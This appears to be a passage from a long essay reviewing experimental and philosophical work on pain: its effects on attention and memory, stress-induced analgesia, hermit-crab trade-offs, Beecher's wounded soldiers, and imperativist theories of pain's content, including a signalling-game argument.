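Executive attention resolves conflicts between competing responses, as the Stroop task requires. Gong and colleagues found no significant effect of pain on it, but the confidence interval ran from 69 milliseconds faster to 60 milliseconds slower, so the true effect could be large in either direction. One of the two studies had also found that pain slowed some people down and sped others up, a difference that an average hides. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence against Moore, Keogh and Eccleston's finding that pain disrupts complex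 tasks, especially as it left out the n-back, switching and divided-attention tasks on which they had found impairment. It is harder to reconcile with their finding that pain spared a task of watching for targets, because Gong and colleagues measured alerting with that kind of task.

More recent results are also mixed. *The impact of pain on memory*, published in December 2025, reports an experiment with a publicly registered protocol and a sample size calculated in advance. Of the 173 participants, 59 had chronic back pain, 55 had chronic migraine and 59 had neither. They sorted pictures into living and non-living things, sometimes while electrical pulses hurt the forehead or lower back, and then took a surprise memory test. Pain sped up their sorting, so reaction times alone would have suggested that pain helps, but participants later recognised fewer of the pictures they had seen while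 in pain. The researchers had expected pain to affect the patients more than the healthy participants, but it did not. The results also did not depend on whether the pain was in the head or the back.

A 2024 pilot study of period pain, *A pilot longitudinal study of decrease in cognitive functions*, found a much larger effect. On a test that required women to respond to some signals and hold back for others, average scores fell from 67 on a day without pain to 59 on the most painful day (d = 1.2). Their ability to repeat digits backwards hardly changed (d = 0.18). But hormone levels and probably tiredness also differed between the two days, so pain may not account for the whole drop. *The effect of pain on reference memory for duration* found that pain did not harm people's memory for how long something had lasted, which seems to have surprised the researchers.

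Few researchers in the field try to reproduce basic findings, as Attridge, Eccleston and colleagues remark in *Headache impairs attentional performance*. Their study repeated an earlier one on headache with a broader sample and again found impairment. On present evidence, pain interferes with some tasks, but the average effect is usually small, and nobody can yet predict well which tasks it will affect.

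### Whether only pain does this

Any sudden stimulus can distract people, so experimenters have to compare pain with another stimulus to find out what pain adds. The comparisons have mostly been weak. Crombez and colleagues used a picture of a face, which differs from a shock in almost every respect. Keogh and colleagues gave their control group no stimulus. Others have used a plate that was warm or at about skin temperature.

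Attridge and colleagues point out that harmless warmth raised switch costs in Moore, Keogh and Eccleston's switching experiment, whereas pain produced only a trend in that direction. On that measure, a noticeable sensation on the skin seems to have been enough to interfere with performance.

Warmth is also a poor control because it is pleasant or neutral. If painful heat disrupts a task more than warmth does, the reason could be that the heat hurts or only that it is unpleasant. A better control would be equally unpleasant but not painful, such as a harsh noise that participants rate as being as unpleasant as the heat. *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* made a similar comparison between painful heat and aversive sound, after noting that several earlier studies had used controls that were not aversive. It found a brain area whose response to painful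 heat did not depend only on general features of a stimulus, such as how much it stands out. But the study measured brain activity, so it does not show whether the heat would have disrupted a task more than the sound.

Sinke and colleagues write that earlier work has shown the interruption to be specific to pain and not solely a result of how aversive the stimulus is. Their own experiment cannot confirm this, because it compared painful heat with a plate at 35°C and not with something equally unpleasant but painless. If they are right, something besides unpleasantness, perhaps that pain concerns damage to the body, must also raise pain's priority. Eccleston and Crombez's model is consistent with either result, because they never claimed that only pain interrupts attention.

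### Felt pain in every experiment

Experimenters usually set the strength of the heat or shock by asking each volunteer when it hurts. This helps them cause similar pain in everyone, but it also means that every volunteer who receives a painful stimulus feels pain. As the stimulus gets stronger, nociception, felt pain and the pressure to respond tend to increase together. Slower responses could equally mean that the feeling takes up attention or that the damage signal gains priority in the brain and the feeling merely accompanies it.

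Tabry, Vogel and colleagues (2020), in *Inter-individual predictors of pain inhibition during performance of a competing cognitive task*, came closer to separating these possibilities. They had 41 adults do a 2-back task with either painful heat or warmth and rate the sensation on each trial. Averaged over all trials, pain had little effect on performance, with scores of 0.84 with pain and 0.86 with warmth, where 1 is perfect (d = 0.28, not significant). But participants did worse on trials where they reported a stronger sensation, even after the researchers controlled for temperature. Temperature no longer predicted performance once the researchers controlled for the ratings.

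The same temperature does not always produce the same signal in the brain. On some trials a stronger nociceptive signal may have reached the brain, and this could have both raised the pain rating and disrupted the task, so the feeling itself may not have caused the interruption. Task performance also seems to affect pain, since participants in the same experiment reported less pain on trials where they performed well.

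In the 1996 tone experiment, if the volunteers were still in pain at 1,500 milliseconds, then feeling pain was not sufficient to disrupt their performance at that moment, though it might still be necessary. Testing this would require measuring whether people perform a task more slowly when given a noxious stimulus they do not report feeling than when given no stimulus. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

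Even a clear result could be interpreted in more than one way. If unreported stimuli slowed participants down, they might have felt something too faint or brief to mention. If the stimuli had no effect, signals too weak to feel might also be too weak to interrupt. The most informative experiment would keep the nociceptive signal equally strong on every trial and compare the trials on which people felt it with those on which they did not.

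## When other goals win against pain

Pain does not always lead to escape. Volunteers in pain experiments keep pressing buttons while a hot plate hurts their arms, and the woman with the sprain can limp to the station if she has to. Whether people lack control over pain, as a program lacks control over a non-maskable interrupt, depends on whether control means acting against the pain, turning attention away from it or switching the signal off.

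### Acting against a pain

In the late 1950s, Lambert, Libman and Poser, at McGill University, found that pride could make people bear more pain. *Pain Sensitivity*, Joanna Bourke's history of beliefs about who feels pain and how much, describes the experiment. The researchers casually told Jewish women that Jews withstood pain less well than non-Jews, and the women then tolerated much more of it. Protestant women did not react to a similar comparison with non-Protestants, but they too tolerated more pain after hearing that Christians withstood it less well than Jews.

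Tolerance is the most pain a person will accept before wanting it to stop. A tolerance test cannot show whether the women felt as much pain as before but had a stronger reason to put up with it, or whether pride dulled the pain. Harold Wolff and Stewart Wolf, who studied pain in the 1950s, found that most people begin to perceive pain at about the same intensity but differ widely in when they react to it. That makes it more likely that the women were putting up with pain that had not been dulled.

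Some animals also tolerate noxious stimuli when escaping would mean losing something useful. Hermit crabs protect their soft abdomens by living in empty snail shells, and they prefer the shells of some species to others. In *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, Elwood and Appel (2009) gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer left when the shell was of a preferred species. Most crabs stayed, but when Elwood and Appel offered them a new shell, shocked crabs were more likely than unshocked ones to move in, and they approached it sooner and inspected it less. In a companion experiment, Appel and Elwood increased the shock in steps, and crabs in preferred shells left at higher shock intensities than crabs in less preferred shells.

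The crabs' response depended on the quality of the shell they stood to lose, so leaving the shell is not a fixed reflex. Their nervous systems must somehow combine shell quality with the strength of the shock. The crabs also stayed interested in a new shell after the shock ended, which a simple reflex would not explain.

The crabs' behaviour does not settle whether they felt anything. A crab would behave the same way if it followed the rule "leave when the shock exceeds a certain level, and set that level higher in a better shell", and an engineer could build a small circuit that followed this rule. A stored value that fell after each shock could explain why the crabs later changed shells so readily. Elwood and Appel claimed only that their results were consistent with pain. Trade-offs are good evidence that a damage signal competes with other demands, but they are evidence of feeling only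 if one already assumes that animals need feeling to compare things as different as a shock and a shell.

### Turning attention from a pain

People who cannot stop a pain often try to think about something else. If attention is limited, a harder task should leave less of it for the pain and so give more relief. McCaul, Monson and Maki (1992) tested this in *Does distraction reduce pain-produced distress among college students?* In four experiments, students held a hand in very cold water while doing tasks that demanded different amounts of attention. The cold was no less distressing during the more demanding tasks.

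Later results have been mixed. Tejera-Alonso, Fernández-Palacios and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Executive Functions and Cognitive Variables in Experimentally Induced Acute Pain*, describe two small studies. In one, eight people reported less pain from heat during a hard version of a Stroop task than during an easy one. In the other, 24 people received painful laser pulses on the hand and rated the pain the same whether they concentrated on it or counted the figures in an optical illusion.

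Buhle and Wager (2010), in *Performance-dependent inhibition of pain by an executive working memory task*, found more support for the idea that pain and other tasks share a limited supply of mental resources. They adjusted the difficulty of an n-back task and the temperature of the painful heat for each participant. Participants reported less pain during the task than while they looked at a similar display with nothing to remember. Hotter stimuli also made them worse at the task, and at any given temperature they did worse on trials that hurt more. So the task and the pain interfered with each other, as they would if both drew on the same supply. Tasks that are too easy for some people and too hard for others may have hidden this interference in earlier studies.

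Tejera-Alonso and colleagues found that pain fell sharply during n-back tasks, but making the task harder had no clear added benefit. They found the temperature that each of 59 healthy adults rated at 70 out of 100 for pain, which was 46.7°C on average. The participants then felt this heat repeatedly during a 1-back task, in which they compared each letter with the one before, and during a harder 2-back task. Pain ratings fell by 26 to 34 points during the 1-back task and by 30 to 38 during the 2-back task, depending on which mental ability the researchers took into account. The difference between the tasks was never statistically significant. People with better memory, attention or self-control did not get more relief, although the researchers had expected them to.

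These figures make the size of the drop look more certain than it is. Every participant has a baseline of exactly 70 because the researchers set the temperature to aim for that rating. They did not then give participants the same series of stimuli without a task. Some of the drop may therefore have come from participants getting used to the heat, or from rating pain differently when judging it was no longer their main job. Tejera-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the two tasks may have been too similar in difficulty to produce different amounts of relief.

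Even on the most generous reading, the heat still hurt during the tasks, with average ratings between about 32 and 44. The participants also could not simply decide to feel less pain. They had to decide to concentrate on the letters, and less pain followed.

### Wounds that did not hurt

Injured people sometimes report no pain. *Battle of Bull Run*, a report on wounded men from the American Civil War, describes asking them how much it had hurt when the bullet struck. Most remembered only a slight burning or smarting, a few remembered fairly severe pain, and others had felt none. Many with quite serious wounds in the thigh or leg had walked from the battlefield to Alexandria or Washington. If their legs did not hurt, they were not acting against pain when they walked.

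The American anaesthetist Henry Beecher studied such cases more systematically in Italy during the Second World War. For *Pain in men wounded in battle* (Beecher, 1946), he took consecutive cases as far as he could. He included men with one of five kinds of severe wound: extensive damage to soft tissue, a compound fracture of a long bone, or a penetrating wound of the head, chest or abdomen. The men had to be mentally clear, and Beecher questioned those in shock only after they had recovered from it.

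Beecher questioned 215 wounded men. About a third said they had no pain and another quarter said they had only slight pain, which leaves roughly two-fifths with moderate or bad pain. Three-quarters did not want pain relief, although by asking he reminded them that they could have it. Points History reports that Beecher put his questions within 12 hours of the injury and that more than 70% of wounded soldiers told him they had no pain. That is more than twice the proportion in his published results, and it may come from confusing men who felt no pain with men who declined relief.

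According to *Pain Sensitivity*, nearly half of the men with abdominal wounds called their pain bad, compared with 12% of those with chest wounds and 7% of those with head wounds. Beecher attributed the difference to blood and gut contents spilling into the abdominal cavity. Even so, many men with abdominal wounds did not complain of serious pain.

Beecher concluded that a severe wound did not make a man less sensitive in general, because a man who said his wound did not hurt would protest as loudly as anyone else when someone clumsily put a needle into his vein. He suggested that strong emotion might block the pain, and that the meaning of the wound mattered. A soldier's wound took him away from exhaustion and the danger of death to the safety of a hospital, and he believed his troubles were nearly over, whereas a civilian's car accident was the start of a disaster. Beecher later reported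 that civilian men were much more likely than the soldiers to want a painkiller after surgery.

This challenged the prevailing view of pain. Djordjevic (2023) explains in *When, How, and Why Did "Pain" Become Subjective?* that many researchers assumed a given injury to the nerve endings produced a given amount of pain, which called for a given dose of morphine. The psychologist Stanley Stevens later proposed a general law of this sort, S = kI^a, where S is the strength of a sensation, I is the intensity of the stimulus, k is a constant that depends on the units, and a is an exponent that depends on the sense and the type of stimulus. The formula has no term for what a person wants, fears or believes. Beecher's soldiers had extensive tissue damage but often no pain, so he concluded that the stimulus alone could not determine the experience.

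That conclusion is well supported, but the explanation in terms of meaning is not. The original study had no comparison group of civilians with similar injuries, and surgical patients differ from wounded soldiers in many ways besides what their wounds mean to them. The soldiers had just been in combat, for example, and some may have played down their pain in front of other wounded men. Beecher also did not compare soldiers who were glad to leave the front with soldiers who were not, which would have been a more direct test of that explanation.

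A later study of civilians counts against relief as a general explanation. In 1982, Melzack, Wall and Ty reported on 138 alert patients at an emergency clinic, none of whom had life-threatening injuries. Fifty-one of them (37%) had felt no pain at the time of injury, according to the study's abstract, which is reproduced in *Latency of acute pain onset* (2005). Most of these patients began to hurt within an hour, but some took nine hours or more. Their main emotions were embarrassment at seeming careless and worry about lost wages, and none saw any advantage in being hurt. So an injury can be painless at first even when the injured person sees no benefit in it. Relief might still help explain why so many of Beecher's men felt little pain hours after being wounded, by which time most of the clinic's patients were hurting.

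Neither the soldiers nor the patients had decided not to feel pain. The surgeon René Leriche, who saw similar cases in the First World War, insisted that willpower had nothing to do with it. He thought that fixed attention or strong emotion changed the body in some way that kept people from feeling the pain.

### How danger turns the signal down

Experiments on animals have since identified a mechanism of the kind Leriche had in mind. In stress-induced analgesia, fear or stress causes the nervous system to weaken damage signals. The periaqueductal grey, a region in the middle of the brain, acts through the brainstem on the spinal cord to reduce how much of the signal from injured tissue reaches the brain. Some of this reduction depends on opioids that the body makes, which act like morphine.

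Lester and Fanselow (1985), in *Exposure to a cat produces opioid analgesia in rats*, gave rats an injection that irritates the paw. Rats normally respond by lifting and licking the paw, but they did so less after exposure to a cat. A drug that blocks opioids reversed this effect, which suggests that the rats licked less because the paw bothered them less, and not just because frightened rats freeze.

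Other experiments measure how long a rat takes to flick its tail away from heat. This movement is a spinal reflex, like the withdrawal of Sherrington's dogs. Rats are slower to flick their tails after a series of stressful shocks. A weaker signal in the spinal cord itself would explain this delay much better than distraction, because the reflex does not depend on attention.

Bolles and Fanselow (1980) explained why suppressing pain might be useful in *A perceptual-defensive-recuperative model of fear and pain*. Pain makes an injured animal rest and tend its wound, which helps it recover. If a predator is close, doing so could get the animal killed, so fear suppresses pain until the danger has passed. Fulkerson and Cohen make a similar point in *The Agony of Reason* about cornered prey, which release opioids just when suffering is no longer useful.

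If Bolles and Fanselow are right, an injured animal apparently has to dull its pain as well as give escape priority over the wound. It could in principle run from a cat with its paw hurting as much as ever, but the pain would presumably still make it limp and draw its attention away from the cat. An unfelt damage signal could cause the same problems if it kept triggering protective movements, so this does not show that the interference comes from feeling.

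Analgesia also makes trade-offs harder to interpret. Magee and Elwood (2016) gave hermit crabs increasingly strong shocks and found that they were less likely to leave their shells when the water smelled of a predator. A strong smell of a harmless animal had a similar effect. The crabs may have registered the shocks fully and stayed because leaving seemed more dangerous, or the smell may have weakened the signal from the shocks. Staying in the shell is consistent with both explanations.

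Analgesia is the way of overriding pain that most resembles masking an interrupt. But the rat cannot turn it on whenever an injury is inconvenient. A cat or some other source of stress must trigger it, much as the wounded soldiers' lack of pain depended on circumstances they had not chosen.

### What remains after the decision

When nothing dulls the pain, a person who decides to bear it has to keep bearing it. Fulkerson and Cohen show what is unusual about this by comparing two decisions. In the first, you have a paper due but want to spend the afternoon at the beach. You weigh the two and choose the beach. The deadline is still a reason to work, and you may feel some regret, but the deadline no longer guides what you do, and you can walk to the beach without a struggle.

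In the second case, you are at the doctor's for a new vaccine that takes two minutes to inject into your arm. If you move too much, the procedure has to start again. You weigh the pain against your long-term health and decide to sit still. The pain keeps pulling you to move even after you decide, so sitting still takes constant effort and you have to "fight through" the pain.

Fulkerson and Cohen argue that a patient who flinches from a vaccine needle differs from a weak-willed dieter who gives in and eats a sundae, because the patient is trying hard not to flinch and struggles even if she succeeds. She also hasn't changed her mind on discovering how much the needle hurts, since a patient who flinches typically still thinks the vaccine is worth it and tries again. Such movements need not be reflexes either. One of the two philosophers has an old chemical burn that itches severely, and sometimes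 walks to the tap to run cold water on it while knowing that this will make the itch worse. Walking to a tap is a controlled action that takes some time, unlike a jerk of the hand.

Knowing that a pain is harmless often does little to weaken the urge to escape it. Fulkerson and Cohen give the example of the thermal grill, which has alternating bars at 40°C and 20°C. Each bar feels harmless alone, but laying a hand across them produces an intense burning sensation. People can check that none of the bars is dangerous, but they still cannot keep their hands on the grill.

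Pain is therefore something like an interrupt that other goals can override but that people can seldom turn off at will. If pain always won, nobody would sit through an injection and no crab would stay in its shell during a shock. People do have some control over pain. Distraction reduces many pains, and Fulkerson and Cohen accept that people can sometimes suppress a pain briefly, with great effort, by convincing themselves that it is doing them good. But unlike a processor, which can return to its program after an interrupt, the patient has to resist the pain for the whole two minutes.

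Fulkerson and Cohen trace the difficulty to the way pain feels. They think a pain gives a person two motives, one to deal with its cause and one to get rid of the experience. The first motive responds to reasons. If a doctor you trust assures you that nothing is wrong with your leg, you stop looking for a treatment for it. But you still want the pain to end, whatever you learn about the leg. They also imagine a perfectly rational creature that would weigh information about damage and disregard it once it had decided what to do. Such a creature would not need to feel pain to act well. On this account, a damage signal without feeling could be ranked against other demands, but it would stop motivating action once they outweighed it.

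But the two cases also differ in a way that could explain the result without appealing to feeling. The needle keeps stimulating the nerves for two minutes, whereas the deadline adds no new stimulus after the decision. A fairer comparison would be with a colleague who phones every minute to ask about the paper. You would then have to keep deciding to stay at the beach, although the calls would not hurt. Fulkerson and Cohen could answer that the calls would be annoying, and they accept that even mild annoyance, such as at dull music in a lift, is a slight form of suffering. That reply would not work for a processor, which must keep stopping for a persistent interrupt signal even when its program has already recorded the fault as harmless.

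## What a pain commands, according to imperative theories

According to Fulkerson and Cohen, a pain keeps drawing a patient's attention because of the way it feels. Imperative theories try to explain that feeling by treating the content of the pain, or at least of its unpleasantness, as a command.

### Why pain was a hard case for intentionalism

Intentionalism is the view that what an experience is like depends on its content. When someone walks barefoot on a beach and feels sand under her feet, the content of her experience is that there is sand underfoot. If she is instead hallucinating in bed, her experience has the same content and feels the same, but the content is false. In this example, from *Imperative Content and the Painfulness of Pain* (Martínez, 2010), intentionalism is appealing because it explains how the experience feels without supposing that the mind contains anything sandy.

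Strong intentionalists hold that an experience's phenomenal character is nothing more than its content. Coninx (2020) explains in *Pain Experiences and Their Link to Action* that they therefore need a content that all pains and only pains have, and that any two pains that feel different must differ in content. Intentionalists disagree about what makes a state conscious. Martínez notes that they agree only that a conscious state's content determines what it is like to be in that state. So such a theory could explain why an ache feels different from an itch without explaining why people feel either.

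Most intentionalists held that pain represents the state of the body. Michael Tye, for example, proposed in 1995 that pains represent bodily damage or disorder. But people treat pains differently from other perceptions. Someone who learns that she hallucinated a red patch will withdraw her claim to have seen one, while someone whose doctors find nothing wrong with his back will still insist that it hurts. If his pain only represented damage, it is unclear why he shouldn't dismiss it as false.

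Intentionalists also had trouble explaining unpleasantness, because a report of damage need not be unpleasant. The philosopher David Armstrong suggested in 1968 that pain involves perceiving a disturbance in the body and wanting the perception to stop. Martínez objects that a person's brain could be wired so that seeing her injured foot immediately made her want to stop seeing it, and the sight still wouldn't hurt. Tye later suggested that a pain represents the damage as bad, which is a form of evaluativism.

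### Commands as a kind of content

Klein recalls in his blog posts on *Imperativism* that he, Richard Hall and Manolo Martínez independently arrived at a different answer at about the same time. All three rejected the assumption that every content is a report. "There is sand underfoot" has indicative content, which describes how things are and can be true or false. "Open the door!" has imperative content, which can't be true or false but has satisfaction conditions, the conditions that must hold for someone to have done as commanded. In this case, the door must be open.

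This would explain why pain still bothers the man with the bad back after a clear scan. If what bothers him is a command, it cannot be false, so the scan gives him no claim to withdraw.

Many philosophers doubt that commands have a distinct kind of content. On the traditional view, "Sam will play it again" and "Play it again, Sam!" have the same content, which the speaker asserts in the first case and orders in the second. Martínez replies by comparing "John told Smith that Smith will go to the store" with "John told Smith to go to the store". Only the first sentence is true if John merely made a prediction, and only the second is true if he gave an order. The difference seems to lie in what John told Smith, which suggests that an order is a distinct kind of content.

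That argument concerns what people say to each other, and an ache in the ankle is not an utterance. To extend it to pain, Martínez draws on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that a state has imperative content if its function is to bring about the situation it represents. On this view, a command doesn't need words, a speaker or feeling. Even a signal in a heating system could be a command, because it could have the function of making a room warmer.

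### From "scratch" to "protect"

Hall began with itches, proposing that their content is "Scratch here!" and that the content of hunger is "Eat something!" This would explain why these sensations seem so closely tied to scratching and eating. Pain has no single matching action, since a person in pain may pull a hand out of a flame, stop running or keep still. In 2007, Klein therefore proposed that the content of a pain is a prohibition. In Klein's view, the content of the pain of a broken ankle is a prohibition against putting weight on it, and that of a burn is a prohibition against letting the burnt skin touch anything. Hall's account of pain is similar, except that he combines the command to stop with a report on the state of the body.

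One of the philosopher Maura Tumulty's two objections to the ban was that a broken ankle keeps throbbing however carefully someone rests it, whereas an itch goes away when someone scratches it. Klein replied that some commands remain in force while people obey them. Bain gives the example "Keep an eye out for wolves!", which nobody finishes obeying by looking around once. Klein's 2015 book, quoted in *Reimagining pain as an allostatic imperative*, describes a pain as a standing command that applies "until explicitly canceled". On this view, the woman sitting on the wall with her sprained ankle is still in pain because the command continues to apply while she obeys it.

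Bain accepts that commands can work like this but objects that Hall and Klein sometimes described a pain as commanding people to *stop* doing something. That command makes sense while the woman is walking, but the same ache may continue after she has stopped or begin while she is resting. "Don't put weight on that ankle!" avoids the problem because it applies whether or not she is standing.

Tumulty's other objection was that some pains come from organs that people can't control. Kidney stones hurt terribly, but nobody can decide to stop using a kidney. Klein at first suggested that such pains forbid large movements of the torso, or some unspecified action. Bain asks whether the pains of childbirth really command the mother to avoid contractions. He also points out that the vaguer a ban is, the less it can explain how one pain differs from another.

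Klein later replaced the ban with a command to protect, partly in response to Tumulty. People can obey this command even for a body part they can't move at will. He now gives the content of every pain the form "Keep B from E (with priority P)!" B is a body part and accounts for where the pain seems to be. E is what the person must prevent from happening to that part or avoid doing with it, and accounts for the pain's quality, such as burning or aching. P is the command's priority and accounts for the pain's intensity.

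| Pain | B | E |
|---|---|---|
| Sprained ankle | the ankle | bearing weight |
| Burnt arm | a patch of skin | touching anything |
| Legs tired from running | the leg muscles | further hard work |

The schema leaves some choice about how to obey the command. Coninx notes that someone with a broken ankle can keep weight off it by limping or by using crutches. The woman with the sprain can also stay on the wall.

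Martínez prefers a command that sets a goal and leaves the action open. His 2010 version is "Don't have this bodily disturbance!", and his later *Pain as Reasons* makes it a command to see to it that some bodily damage does not exist. He argues that Klein's early ban on putting weight on a broken ankle gets the case wrong. The pain gives the injured person a reason to visit a doctor, who will press on the ankle and bend it. A command to get rid of the disturbance could make that visit appropriate, but a command to keep weight off the ankle could not.

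But on the examination table, the patient usually wants to pull her foot away. Klein's command explains that urge better, since in visiting the doctor she acts against the pain for the sake of her health. Martínez's command explains more easily why she made the appointment. The two versions may fit different stages of an injury, the first few seconds and the weeks that follow. In *Imperativism and Pain Intensity*, Klein and Martínez play down the difference, because on both accounts a person satisfies the command by ceasing to be in a particular bodily state.

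### Commands that nobody can satisfy

Phantom limb pain seems wrong about something, rather like a hallucination, yet many philosophers think a pain can't be right or wrong. Klein tries to accommodate both thoughts by distinguishing what a command expresses from what it presupposes. "Close the door!" presupposes a door, so in a room without one, the command is misleading but not false. A pain in a missing hand is misleading in the same way, because it presupposes a hand.

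Tumulty pointed out that someone with no hand can't protect it. In his second group of posts on *Imperativism*, Klein accepts this but denies that it counts against the theory. People can receive commands they know they can't obey and still feel moved to try. Friends who have been in the army told him that this is one of the more unpleasant features of boot camp. The objection would be serious if the content of the pain were "You ought to protect your hand", since philosophers commonly hold that people are only obliged to do what they can. That condition doesn't apply to the command "Protect your hand!"

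Klein thinks commands that can't be satisfied also help explain what is so bad about chronic pain. Van Damme and colleagues similarly described patients whose goal of being free of pain stays active because they never reach it. In both accounts, the problem is a demand that the person can do nothing to end.

### Whether pains are only commands

Klein defends pure imperativism, the view that pains have no content except commands. Hall holds a hybrid view, on which a pain also describes the condition of the body, and Martínez did too at first. Klein uses the command to explain the pain itself, including any pain that is not unpleasant, whereas Martínez uses it to explain only a pain's unpleasantness. Klein admits that his view is "a hard sell" and says he is the only pure imperativist he knows of.

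A hybrid theorist can explain a pain's location and quality by its descriptive content, and needs the command only to explain the pain's urgency. The hybrid view also fits research that separates a sensory side of pain from an affective one. Martínez cites a finding that it takes less morphine to reduce the affective side than the sensory side.

Klein has to explain how a pain feels entirely by what it commands. According to Bain's (2017) *Review of Klein, Colin. What the Body Commands*, Klein treats a sharp pain in the hand as a command to withdraw the hand quickly, and a dull ache as a command to treat it gingerly. Bain doubts that this will work for finer differences, such as that between burning and stinging, because the commands would have to specify actions in such detail that people would have little freedom in how to obey them. Klein also explains where a pain is felt by where it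 directs attention and care. Bain argues that hunger directs attention to the mouth, but people don't feel hunger there.

Klein argues for purity on the grounds that pains are poor sources of information. He describes lifting a heavy weight at the gym and feeling pain in his lower back. He often can't tell whether he has hurt himself, is about to, or is merely tired, but he has no doubt that he should stop. This is a good reason to think that people learn little from pain about its cause, but a weaker reason to think that they learn nothing from it about the body, since Klein knows at once that the trouble is in his back. He would say that the command "Protect your lower back!" is enough to account for this.

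### Pain as a relative of hunger

Klein groups pain with hunger, thirst, itch, the need to urinate and the feeling of suffocation. He calls them homeostatic sensations because each moves a person to do something that keeps the body within safe limits. None of them is very informative about its cause. The feeling of suffocation, for example, comes from a build-up of carbon dioxide rather than a lack of oxygen, but breathing usually deals with both.

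These sensations leave people more freedom than a reflex does, but less than an ordinary desire. Someone who is hungry and thirsty, and sees a lion beside the berries, can drink at the river first and eat later. She can choose when and how to eat, but her hunger will keep moving her to do it. Klein thinks a command suits this role better than information does. When two people are carrying a sofa and one is about to crush his fingers, "Drop your end!" is more useful than a description of the danger.

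In his book, Klein argues that pain functions to make people rest an injured part until it heals. As evidence, he notes that people who can't feel pain tend to die young, and he thinks they die mainly from small injuries that accumulate without healing rather than from dramatic accidents. Bain objects that someone who leaps out of a scalding shower is defending herself, not recuperating. A general command to protect the body covers both cases, but the objection suggests that pain has at least two functions, and the evidence about unhealed injuries bears mainly on recuperation.

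### Why the body's commands move people

People ignore many commands. A parent whose five-year-old orders her to bed without dinner, for example, will probably feel no urge to go. Klein therefore has to explain why a command from the body motivates anyone.

Klein borrows an account of authority from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz. Someone who accepts a source as an authority takes its commands as reasons to act, without first working out whether each one is a good idea. She also has a reason to keep taking each command into account. A driver who accepts the authority of the police pulls over when an officer signals, without weighing the merits of stopping. In Klein's view, people accept their own bodies as authorities in this way. The woman with the sprain doesn't deliberate about whether her ankle needs protection, and she can limp to the station while still treating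 the ache as a reason to sit down.

Assaf, the reader who imagined someone limping away from a wolf, thought this comparison failed because pain seemed to him less like an order to jump out of a plane than like a push. A soldier who concludes that her commander has no right to give an order will no longer feel moved to obey it, but a hurt ankle still slows down a runner who concludes that her pain has no right to command her.

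Klein answers that once people deliberate about an authority's individual commands, they have stopped treating it as an authority. In his view, people accept the body's authority because they care about their bodies. This care comes before any reasoning, so reasoning can seldom remove it. He uses the same idea to explain pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people say they feel pain but are not moved by it.

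Bain's review presents a dilemma for this account. If accepting the body's authority just means being disposed to obey it, the idea explains very little. If it means regarding the body's commands as reasons, it seems too sophisticated for babies and animals, and pain certainly motivates them. Klein's best reply is to appeal to care, since a baby or a dog might care about its body without thinking about authority. He would still have to explain what this care is, beyond a readiness to protect the body.

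Martínez avoids the dilemma by dropping acceptance. He imagines a girl named Celia, who turns off the light when her father uses his serious tone. She may believe that he is in charge of bedtime, but pain moves creatures that have no such beliefs. Martínez suggests that people's nervous systems give pains a certain weight in deciding what to do, and that people can do little to change that weight. On this view, the body's authority is a priority that a person can't easily lower, much like the fixed priority of a non-maskable interrupt.

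### A signalling game inside the body

Gualtiero, a reader of Klein's blog, worried that philosophers could invent a content to match any feeling. He asked whether there was an independent way to decide which content an experience has. Klein said he looks at the biological role of pain and at how it works and breaks down. He and Martínez also developed a more formal test.

The test uses the philosopher David Lewis's model of communication. As *Communication and Representation* (2020) describes it, a sender observes the state of the world and produces a sign. A receiver sees only the sign and chooses an act. Each combination of state and act gives each of them a payoff. Lewis had two people in mind, but Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, apply the model within a single organism. The sender can be the part of the nervous system that registers the state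 of the tissue, and the receiver the part that organises behaviour. They share the payoffs, because what is good for one is good for the other.

According to the *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024), Martínez and Klein's game concerns pressure on the body. In healthy tissue, the best response is low-priority protection for mild pressure and high-priority protection for severe pressure. Inflammation changes what the tissue needs. The table below simplifies the game, using illustrative payoffs and assuming that inflamed tissue needs urgent protection even from mild pressure.

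| Tissue and pressure | Low-priority protection | High-priority protection |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, mild | 1 | 0 |
| Healthy, severe | 0 | 1 |
| Inflamed, mild | 0 | 1 |
| Inflamed, severe | 0 | 1 |

The sender needs only two messages to get the full payoff every time. It sends one for healthy tissue under mild pressure and the other for the remaining three rows. The second message determines what the receiver should do, but doesn't indicate whether the pressure is severe or whether the tissue is inflamed.

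Mutual information measures this difference. It is how much one learns about one thing by observing another, in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds gives one bit. If the four rows are equally likely, the messages have probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, so there are 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which message is sent. Since each message goes with one action, the message carries all 0.81 bits of information about the action.

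The message carries less information about the pressure than about the action. When the pressure is severe, the receiver always gets the second message, so there is no uncertainty about which message it will get. When the pressure is mild, the two messages are equally likely, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The average is half a bit, so the message carries 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits about the pressure. Martínez and Klein's own game also has messages that carry more information about actions than about states, and they conclude that the content of pain is mainly imperative.

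We usually learn something fairly definite about the world from vision, but this leaves open how to respond. Someone who sees rain might open an umbrella, bring in the washing or stay at home. Pain, by contrast, has many kinds of cause, including a fresh injury, a hand too close to a fire, hard exercise and a weeks-old sprain. Klein thinks these cases share a need for protection.

The result depends on what counts as a state. In the simplified game, if a state is the combination of pressure and tissue condition, each row is a separate state and determines the message. The message then carries 0.81 bits about the state, as much as it carries about the action. An opponent could also say that "this part needs protection" is a state of the body, and that the message reports it perfectly. Klein considers such descriptions a cheat, because they pick out the state only by the action it calls for.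 That complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the game's mathematics, which isn't enough to determine whether the signal is a command or a report.

The argument also supports a hybrid theory better than a purely imperative one. Even in the calculation that favours commands, the message carries 0.31 bits of information about the pressure, and the word "predominantly" in the paper's title allows for some indicative content.

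The signals in the game also don't have to be felt. If many different faults made a processor run the same handler, its interrupt would count as mainly imperative by the same measure. The game may help show what a pain signal means to the rest of the nervous system, but an unfelt signal could mean the same thing.

### Headaches, cramps and spiders

Some pains don't seem to protect anything. Resting a body part won't cure cancer in it, and protecting the head doesn't obviously help a headache. Klein replies that a headache still carries a clear command, to protect the head, even if obeying it does no good. Like Descartes, he thinks even the best possible pain system would sometimes go wrong. For example, receptors that cause pain during a temporary shortage of blood might be useful in a hard-working muscle, and the body may have grown the same receptors in the head, where they are less useful.

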